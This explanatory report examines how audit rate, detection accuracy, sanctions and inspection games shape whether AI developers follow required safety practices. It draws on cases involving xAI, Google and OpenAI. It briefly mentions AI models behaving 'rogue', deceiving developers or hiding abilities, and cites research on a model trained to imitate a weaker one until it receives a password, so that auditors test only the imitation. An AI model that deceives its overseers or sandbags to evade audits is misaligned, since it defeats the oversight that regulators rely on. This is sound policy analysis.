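# How audit strength affects whether AI developers follow required safety practices when violations are hard to detect

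## What audits of AI developers look for and why violations stay hidden

In an audit of an AI developer, a regulator or independent auditor checks whether a company that trains AI models has followed the safety rules that apply to it. These rules may require the company to test a model before anyone uses it, install safeguards or keep records of its work. Their effect on what companies do depends largely on whether audits can find violations, which are often hard to detect in AI development.

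Suppose a rule requires a company to run a full risk test, which takes three weeks, before its own staff start using a new model. The engineers want the model now, so the company runs a four-day version that leaves out the slowest parts. It then files a report on the usual form, with the date, the name of the model, a list of risks and a signature. A report on the full test would have looked the same and would probably have reached the same verdict. Staff begin to use the model and nothing goes wrong. An official who reads the file a year later has no reason to suspect that the company shortened the test.

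The company in this case is the developer, meaning the firm that trains the model and must follow the rules. The risk test is a required practice, meaning any step in development that a rule prescribes, whether a test, a safeguard or a record. A violation is any failure to follow a required practice, whether or not it causes damage, so cutting the test short is a violation even if the model turns out to be harmless. An audit is an outside examination of whether the developer followed its required practices. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, also count internal audits by a company's own team, but they note that outsiders seldom see the results and do not regard them as independent.

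The chance that someone catches the shortened test depends on the audit rate, which is the probability that a given developer or practice is audited in a given period, and on detection accuracy, which is the probability that an audit finds a violation that is there. If violations come to light only through audits, multiplying the two gives the detection probability, the overall chance that someone finds the violation. For example, if a regulator examines one in five internal-use tests each year and recognises a shortened one half the time, the developer faces a one-in-ten chance of discovery. Either auditing twice as many tests or recognising every shortened test would raise that chance to one in five. The extra audits would mainly require more staff, while the better recognition would require better access and more highly skilled staff. Staff, skill, access and money together make up the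 regulator's audit capacity. Audit strength is the combination of audit rate and detection accuracy that the regulator achieves with that capacity.

### Checking the practice and checking the model

An auditor could respond to the case above by running the full risk test on the model. The auditor would learn useful things about the model, but almost nothing about whether the developer ran its own test before staff began using it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as the claim that a test took place, from evaluation, which means measuring the properties of a model, a system or an organisation. It recommends that audits of the most advanced developers include both and cover the company as a whole.

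A developer rarely has just one model. Alongside the public product, it has research versions, previews for partners, variants for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions. An auditor may correctly find that the flagship product is well controlled and still miss a riskier system elsewhere at the company.

A developer can follow every required practice even if those practices are weak, so an audit that confirms compliance doesn't show that the requirements were worth having. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher challenges the current enthusiasm for auditing by arguing that when companies write their own standards, an auditor may confirm perfect compliance with a document that requires very little. The article draws on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks broken safety commitments, and is critical of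 the companies throughout, but its point about audits holds regardless.

### Process rules and outcome rules

The rule in the opening case is a process rule, which prescribes something the developer must do. An outcome rule prescribes a result and lets the developer decide how to achieve it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI models on the pattern of aircraft certification, cites a very exact outcome rule from American regulations for commercial space launches: the expected number of casualties from debris, toxic release and blast may not exceed 0.0001. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set itself a cruder limit when it said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. According to Gallagher, a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9% and explained that the limit did not apply to coding models. That explanation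 is debatable, but anyone could see that the score was above the limit.

Outcome rules are attractive where someone can measure the outcome, but nobody can do this well for the gravest risks from AI. *Certified Safe* contrasts AI with medicines, where regulators can use a century of recorded harms and near-harms to estimate how often a drug will cause a given injury. It concludes that no reliable method yet exists for estimating the probability of most large-scale AI risks. This is one reason policymakers fall back on process rules.

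However, outcomes are weak evidence that a developer followed a process rule. Suppose one model in a hundred has a dangerous flaw that the full test would reveal. A developer that never runs the test will still release, on average, 99 harmless models out of 100, so anyone who looks only at accidents will struggle to distinguish that developer from one that always runs the test.

A bad outcome also may not show whether a developer followed required practices. In July 2026, after an episode of rogue behaviour by OpenAI's models, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026) reported that outside experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its required protections against misalignment for large-scale internal use. These protections should catch a model that deceives its developers or hides its abilities. The question is reasonable,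 but the episode alone cannot settle it. A model might get past safeguards that were fully in place, or the developer might have left some of them out, and the damage could look much the same. Someone has to examine what the developer did to find out which happened.

### Why violations stay hidden

That examination is difficult for several reasons, probably the most important being that developers use some models only internally. When a developer sells a model, users report faults, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors compare it with their own. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a model used only inside the company gets none of this scrutiny, so outsiders know only what the company chooses to disclose. The paper adds a point that bears directly on the opening case, which is that a model can go from experiment to daily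 use so gradually that no single day counts as the start. A rule that requires a test "before" internal use then has no clear deadline.

Anthropic's review of its model Mythos Preview is an example of how little outsiders can see. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of the model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) before letting it work more widely as an agent inside the company. The system card, Anthropic's published safety report on the model, has a section on the review's findings and limitations. The public knows about the review because Anthropic described it, and no customer could have observed whether it lasted the full 24 hours.

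*Certified Safe* reaches a similar judgement by comparing two kinds of evasion. Large-scale secret training is fairly easy to detect because only a few data centres can supply the computing power it needs. Secret use of a model is much harder to detect, because a developer could copy the model straight after a supervised training run and give it to its engineers. The report calls the first problem shallow and the second deep.

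Auditors of a process also depend heavily on records, and the audited company writes most of them. Volkswagen fitted 11 million diesel vehicles with devices that cut emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. When regulators noticed the discrepancy, the company gave them false or incomplete reasons in technical language. Regulators learned about the devices in August 2015 from an employee who defied his supervisors' instructions. The regulators already had measurements that contradicted the company's account, but an auditor who has only a developer's own report on a risk test has nothing to check it against. Brundage and colleagues therefore expect the less intensive kinds of audit to catch honest errors more often than deliberate deception.

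Poor records make the auditor's work harder even when nobody intends to deceive. Verma and colleagues describe an industry in which developers work on several projects at once and often treat documentation as a time-consuming extra. When a log is missing, the developer may have skipped the test, or an engineer may have run it without recording it. If a rule requires the log, its absence violates that rule, but the auditor still can't tell from the missing log whether anyone ran the test.

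Sometimes a developer runs a real test and records it accurately, but on a different version of the model from the one it released. On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini models. The update scored 84.6% on a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, where the earlier Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google had committed to new risk evaluations after a material increase in performance. Gallagher reports that a spokesperson, when asked about these evaluations, said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. When asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had carried out further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. The results table in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think* now lists the February version under the 3.1 name, and an independent review, *Gemini 3.1 Pro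 Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, also identifies it as a configuration of the newer model. The review also reports Google's position that its framework did not strictly require new tests. Google may well have tested the right model in time, but for a week people outside the company could not tell which model the published evaluations described.

Much smaller changes can have the same effect. Brundage and colleagues note that, for example, a new tool, a looser filter or a different rule for routing requests between models can alter the risk while the underlying model stays the same. Researchers have also shown that a developer could deceive auditors by training a model to imitate a weaker one until it receives a password. An auditor without the password would test only the imitation.

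In other cases, most of the facts are public and the dispute is over what the rule means. OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* says that OpenAI was treating it as the company's first model with High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that this classification triggered the same misalignment safeguards that experts would ask about again in July, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. According to Nolan (2026), *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. The company conceded that its framework was "ambiguous" on this point and that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. Nathan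 Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

Even an auditor with access to every company document would have to decide how to interpret this rule, and would then need a measurement that OpenAI itself could make only indirectly, using a proxy. Public rules raise similar problems. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) collects arguments for and against the view that the European Union's AI law covers models used only internally.

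*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares specific rules with high-level principles such as "AI systems should be safe and secure". Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Because safety practices are still immature, the chapter recommends starting mostly with principles, with close oversight of how developers comply, and moving towards specific rules later. That seems sensible, but it relies heavily on oversight at a time when, as the chapter itself assumes, regulators have limited expertise and access to information.

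Finally, the harm that might expose a violation may come late or not at all. In 1937 the control laboratory of S.E. Massengill, an American drug company, cleared a liquid version of a common medicine after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. Nobody tested it for toxicity until doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths a month after it was shipped, and more than 100 people had died by the time inspectors recovered the remaining stock. The omission was not a violation in the sense used here, because regulators could not demand evidence of safety before sale until Congress gave them that power in 1938. But if the solvent in the medicine had been harmless, nobody outside the laboratory would have had reason to ask which tests it had run. Most shortened tests of AI models will probably go unnoticed in the same way, because the model turns out to be harmless. If a model does cause harm, the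 harm may surface months later, after the developer has changed the model several times.

Developers do not necessarily break their rules often. *Certified Safe* argues that a company which needs a regulator's approval for each new model has good reason to comply, since a penalty could leave it far behind its competitors, though it also expects the temptation to break the rules to grow as models become more valuable. It therefore matters how likely discovery must be before a developer will run the full test. A one-in-ten chance may be enough, or the chance may have to be far higher. The regulator's response to weak detection matters just as much. Audits cost money, and an agency that seldom finds the violations that exist may decide that looking for them is not worth the expense, which developers can anticipate.

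## How likely detection must be before a developer complies

Whether a one-in-ten chance of discovery is enough to make a developer comply depends on how much it gains by shortening the test and how much it loses if caught. The usual way to compare the two comes from *Crime and Punishment* (1968), in which the economist Gary Becker assumed that people break a law when they expect to do better by breaking it than by spending their time and money on something else. He meant this to cover tax evasion and traffic offences as well as robbery, and later economists have applied it to companies that ignore safety and environmental rules.

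### The deterrence threshold

The gain from violating, g, is what the developer saves or earns by skipping a required practice. The sanction, S, is everything the developer loses if its violation is detected rather than staying hidden. It includes the fine, any gain the developer must give up, delays to its products and damage to its reputation. P is the probability of detection.

A developer that complies gains nothing and loses nothing. One that violates the rule keeps g if nobody finds out, which happens with probability 1 − P, and ends up with g − S if somebody does. On average, then, the violation is worth

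(1 − P) × g + P × (g − S) = g − P × S.

A developer that weighs only money complies when the expected penalty, P × S, is at least the gain from violating, g. Dividing by S gives the deterrence threshold, g/S, which is the probability of detection above which complying is more profitable. Polinsky and Shavell (2005) use the same condition in their survey of the field, *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, and assume that someone who would do equally well either way obeys the rule.

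Suppose that shortening the test saves the developer $10 million, because its engineers get the model more than two weeks sooner, and that discovery would cost it $40 million. The threshold is 10/40, or 0.25. At a detection probability of 0.1, the developer gains $10 million and expects to lose $4 million, so it shortens the test. Doubling only the audit rate or only detection accuracy would not deter it, so the regulator would have to double both. These figures are illustrative, and only their ratio affects the threshold.

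If the regulator merely makes the developer run the full test late, the developer forfeits only the $10 million it had saved. S then equals g and the threshold is 1, so the developer has no financial reason to comply unless discovery is certain. To deter violations when discovery is less likely, a sanction must cost the developer more than it gained by violating.

### Audit rate and detection accuracy

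The detection probability P is the audit rate a multiplied by the detection accuracy d. If a regulator audits every year but recognises a shortened test only one time in five, then a = 1, d = 0.2 and P = 0.2. The developer expects to lose $8 million and violates the rule. If the regulator instead audits every second year but recognises four shortened tests in five, then a = 0.5, d = 0.8 and P = 0.4. The expected loss rises to $16 million, so the developer complies, although the regulator carries out half as many audits.

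Low accuracy also limits what extra audits can achieve, because with one audit per period, P can never exceed d. If d is below 0.25, the regulator could examine every test at every developer and still fail to deter one that gains 10 by violating and risks 40.

Repeated audits can raise this ceiling if the violation remains discoverable. Two annual audits with d = 0.2 would find a lasting violation with probability 1 − 0.8², or 0.36. That is enough to deter in this example, though well below the 0.8 that a single accurate audit achieves over the same two years. But the calculation assumes that each audit has an independent chance of finding the violation. If the auditor missed the shortened test because its report looked like the report on a full one, reading the same report a year later will probably not help, and the probability stays close to 0.2.

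Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, work through a similar case. An auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and finds a deficiency in an inspected control with probability 0.8. The chance of catching a particular deficient control is 0.32 in one audit and 0.686 over three, again assuming the audits are independent. They conclude that regulators should improve accuracy or choose controls more cleverly instead of adding auditors. But perfect accuracy would raise the 0.32 only to 0.40, whereas inspecting all 20 controls would raise it to 0.80. Their conclusion therefore depends on cost, since they expect automated checks to improve accuracy almost for free. That may be true of routine data controls, but it seems less likely for AI safety tests, where accuracy depends on skilled staff and good access.

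### One developer and many

A single developer with g = 10 and S = 40 complies when the probability of detection, P, is at least 0.25 and violates the rule otherwise, so raising P from 0.05 to 0.24 does not change its behavior.

Across many developers, how compliance changes with P depends on how their gains differ. Polinsky and Shavell describe the gains in a population by a density, which gives the share of people at each level of gain. The share that complies at a given P is the share whose gain is no larger than P × S. The table compares two imaginary industries of 100 developers, in which every developer faces a sanction of $40 million. In one, gains are spread evenly from zero to $20 million. In the other, 80 developers have gains spread evenly between $9 million and $11 million, ten have gains of $2 million, and ten have gains above $20 million.

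| Detection probability | Expected loss ($ million) | Developers complying, gains spread evenly | Developers complying, gains clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.20 | 8 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.225 | 9 | 45 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.275 | 11 | 55 | 90 |
| 0.40 | 16 | 80 | 90 |

When developers' gains from violating are spread evenly, each increase in detection leads a few more developers to comply. In the clustered industry, the regulator could double the detection probability from 0.10 to 0.20 without changing compliance, but raising it from 0.225 to 0.275 would lead 80 more developers to comply. A trial may therefore find no effect from more auditing because it didn't raise detection quite far enough.

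In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) prove a related result about people who fake information to get past a scoring system, such as loan applicants who overstate their assets. In their model, extra auditing achieves the most where it reaches the level needed to deter many applicants whose faking is worth stopping. These may not be the applicants with the largest fakes.

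Developers also differ in how much they would lose if caught. If each gains $10 million from a violation, a detection probability of 0.25 deters only those that would lose at least $40 million. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a uniform audit rate deters only developers with enough to lose, and that when audits are expensive, the best rate can leave some developers undeterred. Some remaining violations therefore don't prove that auditing has failed.

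A developer that stops violating one rule may start violating another. In a numerical example from the same paper, a rejected loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6, overstate assets at a cost of 0.2 or inflate income at a cost of 0.3. Being caught in either lie costs a further 2. If each lie has a 5% chance of detection, the applicant overstates assets, which costs 0.3 on average. If each has a 40% chance, the applicant earns the credential. But if the lender raised the detection rate to 40% only for assets, the applicant would inflate income, which would cost 0.4 on average, still less than the credential. Similarly, if a regulator checks risk tests thoroughly but barely checks security measures, a developer may test properly and skimp on security.

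### Whether large fines can replace detection

Because only the product of P and S matters to a developer of this kind, the regulator could lower P and raise S without changing the developer's incentive to comply. A detection probability of 0.25 with a sanction of $40 million gives the same expected loss, $10 million, as a probability of 0.01 with a sanction of $1 billion. Less detection saves money on auditors, while a larger fine only transfers more money from one party to another. Becker concluded that if offenders are indifferent to risk, society does best to reduce the detection probability almost to zero and raise the fine to compensate.

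Becker did not recommend this for every kind of offender. People with experience of the courts generally held that the likelihood of conviction deters more than the severity of the punishment. In Becker's framework, this means that offenders like taking risks, and the best policy for such offenders usually keeps both the probability of conviction and the punishment moderate. It is hard to say whether AI developers like taking risks. A start-up that must impress investors within months may take risks that an established company would not.

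Governments can often raise fines before reaching any limit. Polinsky and Shavell observe that fines on companies for health and safety violations are often tiny compared with the companies' assets, and argue that in such areas governments could double fines and spend less on enforcement without losing deterrence. In the worked case, however, doubling the sanction to $80 million would lower the detection probability needed for compliance only to 0.125. If the probability were 0.1, the developer would still shorten the test unless the sanction reached $100 million.

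The law may not allow that much. If it caps the fine at $30 million and the developer's other losses come to $20 million, S cannot exceed 50 and the threshold cannot fall below 0.2. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti include such a cap in their model because without one an auditor could keep deterrence constant by raising the fine as detection fell towards zero.

A company's assets also limit how much a fine can deter it. A developer that can pay no more than $25 million before going bankrupt will comply only if the chance of detection is at least 0.4, however large the legal fine is. This limit weakens deterrence most for small developers with few assets, but a rich company can also be hard to deter if it stands to gain a lot from a violation.

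Very high fines for small violations also leave little room to punish larger ones more heavily. Suppose the detection probability is 0.2 and the sanction is $40 million for every violation. Shortening the test gains $10 million and costs $8 million on average, a net gain of $2 million. Skipping the test and inventing the report gains $18 million at the same expected cost, a net gain of $10 million, so the developer prefers the worse violation. If the sanction for inventing the report were $100 million, the expected loss would be $20 million and the developer would prefer the shortened test. Economists call this use of higher sanctions to discourage worse violations marginal deterrence. Polinsky and Shavell point out that keeping fines for lesser violations low enough to leave a gap means deterring fewer of them.

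They also argue for keeping detection reasonably high because an auditor who reads a developer's records can find several kinds of violation, just as a police officer beside a road can notice both littering and speeding. The chance of detection must be high enough to deter the gravest violations, for which the fine may already be at its maximum. Since the same audits cover lesser violations, the fines for those can be modest.

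Finally, courts may refuse to impose extreme punishments. Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when penalties are very high, and that the death penalty applied to many lesser crimes in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century England but was seldom carried out. He used the probability of conviction, whereas P × S assumes that every detected violation leads to the full sanction. Suppose a regulator detects one violation in ten and raises the sanction from $40 million to $200 million. If courts imposed the old sanction for every detected violation but impose the new one for only three in ten, the expected loss rises from $4 million to just $6 million. The larger sanction also gives the developer more reason to hide violations, which would lower P. Polinsky and Shavell mention this response too.

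### A calculation from data protection

Darapaneni and colleagues apply Becker's condition to India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023. In their example, compliance costs a company 10 crore (100 million) rupees a year. The maximum fine for failing to safeguard personal data is 250 crore, and they add 100 crore for lost reputation. They use a probability of 0.15 that a data breach occurs and that the regulator detects and punishes it. The expected cost of not complying is therefore 0.15 × 350, or 52.5 crore, more than five times the cost of complying. Complying is cheaper as long as that probability is above 10/350, or about 0.029.

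They infer that the fines are large enough and that compliance depends on the regulator's ability to detect violations. The maximum fine comes from the Act, but the other figures are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. If the company expected only a tenth of the maximum fine and a tenth of the reputational loss, the threshold would be 10/35, or 0.29, slightly above the worked case's threshold.

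The definition of the probability matters more for AI developers. In this example, a company is sanctioned only if a breach occurs. Suppose a regulator likewise punished shortened risk tests only when a model caused harm, and one model in a hundred was dangerously flawed, as in the earlier example. Even if every such flaw caused harm and the regulator traced every case to the shortened test, the combined probability would be 0.01. With a sanction of 350, the expected loss would be 3.5, which is less than the gain of 10, so the developer would keep shortening its tests.

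Polinsky and Shavell compare punishing a dangerous act with punishing the harm that follows, using the example of a chemical tank with a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of damage. A $1 million fine that is certain to be imposed for using the tank deters as well as a $10 million fine after a rupture, and the owner is more likely to be able to pay it. The gap between the two fines would be even larger for rare harms from AI. To punish the act itself, the regulator must detect shortened safety tests that have done no damage, so this approach depends on audits.

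### False alarms

Besides missing violations, the only mistake considered so far, an auditor may report a violation that didn't occur. Such a false alarm harms a developer that complied. It also weakens deterrence, a point Polinsky and Shavell credit to the economist Ivan Png's 1986 work.

The reason is that a developer compares what it expects to lose by violating the rule with what it expects to lose by obeying it. Let e be the probability that an audit of a compliant developer ends in a false alarm, and suppose for simplicity that a wrongly accused developer suffers the same sanction. A violator expects to lose a × d × S and a complier a × e × S. Compliance therefore pays when

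a × (d − e) × S ≥ g.

If the regulator audits every second year with d = 0.8 and there are no false alarms, a violator expects to lose $16 million and a complier nothing. Complying pays because the difference is more than the $10 million gain from violating. If one audit in five of a compliant developer produces a false alarm, the complier expects to lose $4 million, and the difference of $12 million is still more than the gain. If the false alarm rate is 0.4, the complier expects to lose $8 million and the difference shrinks to $8 million, so the developer shortens the test even though the auditor is as good as before at catching violators. The developer breaks even at a false alarm rate of 0.3.

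An auditor can easily create this problem by trying to be strict. If the auditor treats every missing log as proof of a skipped test, both d and e rise, because a log may also be missing after a real test. If e rises as much as d, the stricter standard adds nothing to the incentive to run the test, though it gives developers a reason to keep better logs. If d and e are equal, no fine, however large, will deter a developer from skipping the test, because it is equally likely to be fined either way.

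Audit errors can increase care as well as reduce it. Polinsky and Shavell explain that when an auditor measures a developer's precautions imprecisely, the developer may do more than the rule requires to avoid being found in violation. A developer that fears a dispute over whether its test was complete might run it for four weeks instead of three.

False alarms also make extreme fines less attractive. Polinsky and Shavell note that people who obey a law often far outnumber those who break it, so rare but enormous fines expose many law-abiding people to a small risk of ruin, which harms them if they dislike risk. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that an organisation that does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and little detection, while a planner who counts that harm prefers milder penalties and more detection.

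### Whether companies calculate like this

Few people who have worked in a company will think this calculation describes how companies make decisions. Engineers with a deadline shorten a test because they want the model finished, and none of them has estimated P. The people who save time this way often wouldn't have to pay the fine. Some staff would run the full test even without an auditor, because they think it matters.

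Becker expected the objection. He said his approach requires people to commit fewer offences, on the whole, when punishment becomes more likely or more severe, but doesn't require perfect knowledge or rapid calculation. He cited his earlier work suggesting that a higher price may put off impulsive buyers as much as careful ones. His theory also allows for conscience, since it includes a person's willingness to break the law as an influence on behaviour. In the worked case, if the developer's managers would accept a loss of $4 million to avoid breaking a rule, the sanction has to outweigh only $6 million of the gain, and the threshold falls from 0.25 to 0.15.

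This reply supports the direction of the effect well. Better detection should increase compliance even at companies that never write down a probability, and the field studies of other industries discussed later can test whether it does. The reply gives much less support for an exact threshold. A regulator cannot observe how much a developer gains from shortening a test or how strong a manager's conscience is, so it can't know whether a particular developer will comply at a detection probability of 0.15, 0.25 or 0.4. The developer doesn't know the true detection probability either, so it acts on its own estimate. A developer that wrongly believes the probability is 0.4 will run the full test even if the auditor would catch a shortened one only one time in ten.

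## What weak detection does when the regulator chooses whether to audit

The deterrence threshold treats the chance of detection as fixed, but a regulator decides how often to audit, and that decision depends on what it expects developers to do. In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, first published in 1989, Tsebelis (2014) shows why this matters by comparing two decisions. Someone deciding whether to go out without an umbrella needs to know only the probability of rain, because the weather does not respond to the decision. A driver deciding whether to speed faces police who also make choices, and who have little reason to patrol a road where nobody speeds. Tsebelis calls treating the police like the weather the Robinson Crusoe fallacy.

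Mathematicians use inspection games to analyse whether someone will break a rule when an inspector may or may not check. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) traces the earliest to Dresher and Kuhn, who studied arms-reduction treaties that one side might want to break in secret. Later researchers applied inspection games to tax, company accounts and pollution. For AI developers, these games suggest that a regulator with weak detection may stop auditing altogether, and that a heavier fine may not change compliance.

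### The inspection game

A developer chooses whether to comply with a required practice, and a regulator chooses whether to audit. Neither sees the other's choice before making its own. As before, the developer gains g by violating and loses S if the regulator finds out. If there is a violation, an audit finds it with probability d. Each audit costs the regulator c, and finding a violation is worth r to the regulator, perhaps because it can then order the full test before the model does any harm. For an outside auditor, r depends largely on who pays the auditor and for what. On average, the two sides receive the following.

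| | Regulator audits | Regulator does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer violates | Developer g − dS, regulator dr − c | Developer g, regulator 0 |
| Developer complies | Developer 0, regulator −c | Developer 0, regulator 0 |

This example keeps the earlier figures of g = 10 and S = 40 and adds c = 2, r = 20 and d = 0.5. All the figures are illustrative, and all except d are in millions of dollars. An audit then costs a violator an average of $20 million, twice its gain from the violation, and brings the regulator an average of $10 million, five times the cost of the audit.

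If the regulator audited every developer, they would all comply. The regulator would then spend $2 million per audit and find no violations, so it would stop auditing. Developers would then start violating the rule, which would give the regulator a reason to audit again. In each of the four combinations in the table, one side would do better by switching, so none of them is stable.

The game does have a mixed equilibrium, which is a pair of probabilities, one for each side, such that neither side can do better by changing its own. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) compares it to a penalty kick in football. A kicker who always shot left would soon face a goalkeeper who always dived left, so both have to be unpredictable. Each side mixes its choices in the proportion that makes its opponent's options equally good.

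For the developer, this means that the gain from violating equals the expected loss, or g = a × d × S, where a is the audit rate. The equilibrium audit rate is therefore

a = g/(dS).

For the regulator, the cost of an audit must equal what it expects to gain from one. If v is the probability that the developer violates the rule, then c = v × d × r, and the equilibrium violation rate is

v = c/(dr).

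With the figures above, the regulator audits half the time and the developer violates the rule 20% of the time. The violation rate depends on the regulator's costs and rewards, and the audit rate depends on the developer's.

The result doesn't require managers to choose at random whether to run a safety test, and few do. In a large industry, a violation rate of 20% can mean that one developer in five always violates the rule and the rest never do. Kolokoltsov and colleagues study a version in which members of a large population copy whoever seems to be doing better, without calculating anything.

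Developers that gain different amounts from violating the rule can also each make a definite choice. Suppose their gains are spread evenly from zero to $20 million. Auditing is worthwhile for the regulator only while more than 20% of developers violate, so it audits just enough to bring the share down to 20%. Developers with gains above $16 million still violate, and deterring the rest takes an audit rate of 16/(0.5 × 40), or 0.8.

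### How accuracy changes audits and violations

These formulas apply only if d is above both c/r and g/S, because only then do the two sides settle at the mixed equilibrium. Kolokoltsov and colleagues impose the same two conditions on their version of the game. If d is below c/r, an audit costs the regulator more than it brings in even when the developer is certain to be violating the rule, so the regulator doesn't audit and the developer violates. If d is above c/r but below g/S, auditing a violator is worth the cost to the regulator, but the developer does better by violating even if it is audited every time. The regulator therefore always audits and the developer always violates.

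With the illustrative figures, c/r is 0.1 and g/S is 0.25. The table shows the average results for 100 such developers.

| Detection accuracy | Audits | Violations | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 20 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 31 | 12.5 | 3 |

As accuracy improves, the number of audits first rises and then falls. At an accuracy of 0.05, which might describe an official who reads only the developer's own reports, auditing is a waste of money. At 0.2, it is worth auditing everyone, but the expected loss of $8 million is too small to deter violations. Above 0.25, better accuracy lets the regulator audit less. The overall detection probability, a × d, then stays at 0.25 as accuracy improves further, because at any higher probability every developer would comply and the regulator would cut back.

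Most of the improvement in compliance comes when accuracy rises from just below 0.25 to just above it, which cuts violations from 100 to about 40. Quadrupling accuracy from 0.05 to 0.2 prevents no violations.

The number of audits is therefore a poor guide to how well a regulator is doing. An agency that carries out few audits may be unable to recognise violations, or it may recognise them so reliably that it needs few audits. The number of violations found is also a poor guide, since it falls from 20 to 5 between the second and third rows of the table while the number of actual violations falls from 100 to 20.

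If audits are expensive enough that c/r exceeds g/S, there is no longer a range of accuracy in which the regulator audits everyone without deterring anyone. Suppose an audit costs $8 million instead of $2 million, so that c/r is 0.4. At an accuracy of 0.3, auditing every developer would make them all comply, since a violator would expect to lose $12 million. But even if a developer were sure to be violating the rule, auditing it would bring the regulator only $6 million, less than the audit costs. The regulator therefore audits nobody, and everyone violates the rule. This could easily happen with AI developers, because auditing them requires scarce technical staff and extensive access.

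A regulator with limited audit time also has to choose between brief audits of many developers and thorough audits of a few. Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe a result by Avenhaus and Kilgour for one inspector and two inspected parties. The inspector should concentrate on one party, chosen at random, if each extra hour raises the chance of detection by more than the hour before, and divide the time between both if each extra hour adds less. Suppose an auditor has two weeks, and one week at a developer finds 5% of violations while two weeks find 40%. Spending a week at each developer gives both a detection probability of 0.05, but spending two weeks at one chosen at random gives both a probability of 0.2. If a single week found 30%, dividing the time would be better. Shortened AI tests may well be closer to the case where concentrating is better, because an auditor probably needs some time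 to understand a developer's systems before finding anything.

False alarms raise both the violation rate and the audit rate. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes the cost of false alarms in an inspection game between two AI models in training, one that solves problems and one that checks the answers. The same reasoning applies to a regulator. Suppose that at d = 0.5, one in five audits of compliant developers ends in a false alarm, and that each false alarm costs the regulator $5 million in disputes and exposes the developer to the full sanction. Auditing is then worthwhile only if a larger share of developers violate, so the violation rate rises from 20% to about 27%. Because compliant developers can now be sanctioned too, the audit rate needed to keep developers indifferent between complying and violating rises from 50% to about 83%.

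Agarwal and colleagues also warn that the two sides may not settle at the mixed equilibrium, because players who adjust gradually do not generally converge to it. In Rauhut and Junker's computer simulations, crime and inspection both swung widely when players responded perfectly to past experience, although the averages were close to the equilibrium. A real regulator might similarly audit strictly for several years, then neglect auditing once violations became rare.

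### Why a larger fine may not reduce violations

Suppose accuracy is 0.5 and the government doubles the sanction to $80 million. If the audit rate stayed at 50%, a violator would expect to lose $20 million and every developer would comply. But the regulator would then have no reason to audit so often. At the new equilibrium, it audits 25% of the time and developers still violate the rule 20% of the time, because the formula for the violation rate does not include the sanction, S.

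Becker wanted governments to save money by combining large fines with little detection. In the inspection game, the regulator cuts detection on its own when fines rise, and the cut exactly cancels the extra deterrence. This is the paradox of penalties, which Tsebelis stated in the title of a 1990 article, *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls the general pattern the strategic incentive effect, because changing one side's incentives alters only the other side's behaviour.

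Other changes to the developer's incentives also fail to reduce violations. If better software makes the full risk test quicker, so that skipping it saves $6 million instead of $10 million, the audit rate falls from 50% to 30% and the violation rate stays at 20%. Halving the cost of an audit, however, cuts violations to 10% and leaves the audit rate unchanged. If the model is right, a government that wants fewer violations should make auditing cheaper, more accurate or more rewarding for the regulator.

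The paradox applies only when the regulator and developers are at the mixed equilibrium. When accuracy is 0.2, every developer violates the rule because even a guaranteed audit would not deter them. Doubling the sanction to $80 million lowers g/S from 0.25 to 0.125, which makes deterrence possible, and violations fall from 100% to 50%. Raising the sanction again would not reduce violations any more. Many AI violations are hard to detect, so larger fines might still help reduce them.

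The paradox also depends on what the regulator gains from finding a violation. In the version by Kolokoltsov and colleagues, the inspector collects the fine, so a larger fine gives the inspector more reason to inspect as well as deterring violators. Suppose that a violator gains $10 million but, if caught, forfeits it and pays a $30 million fine, and that the regulator values a finding at the combined $40 million. If audits have an accuracy of 0.5 and cost $2 million each, the violation rate is 10%. If the fine doubles to $60 million, a finding is worth $70 million to the regulator, the violation rate falls to about 6%, and the audit rate falls too. Few governments would want a safety regulator to fund itself from fines, but a regulator that earned more public credit for exposing violations with larger penalties would have a similar incentive.

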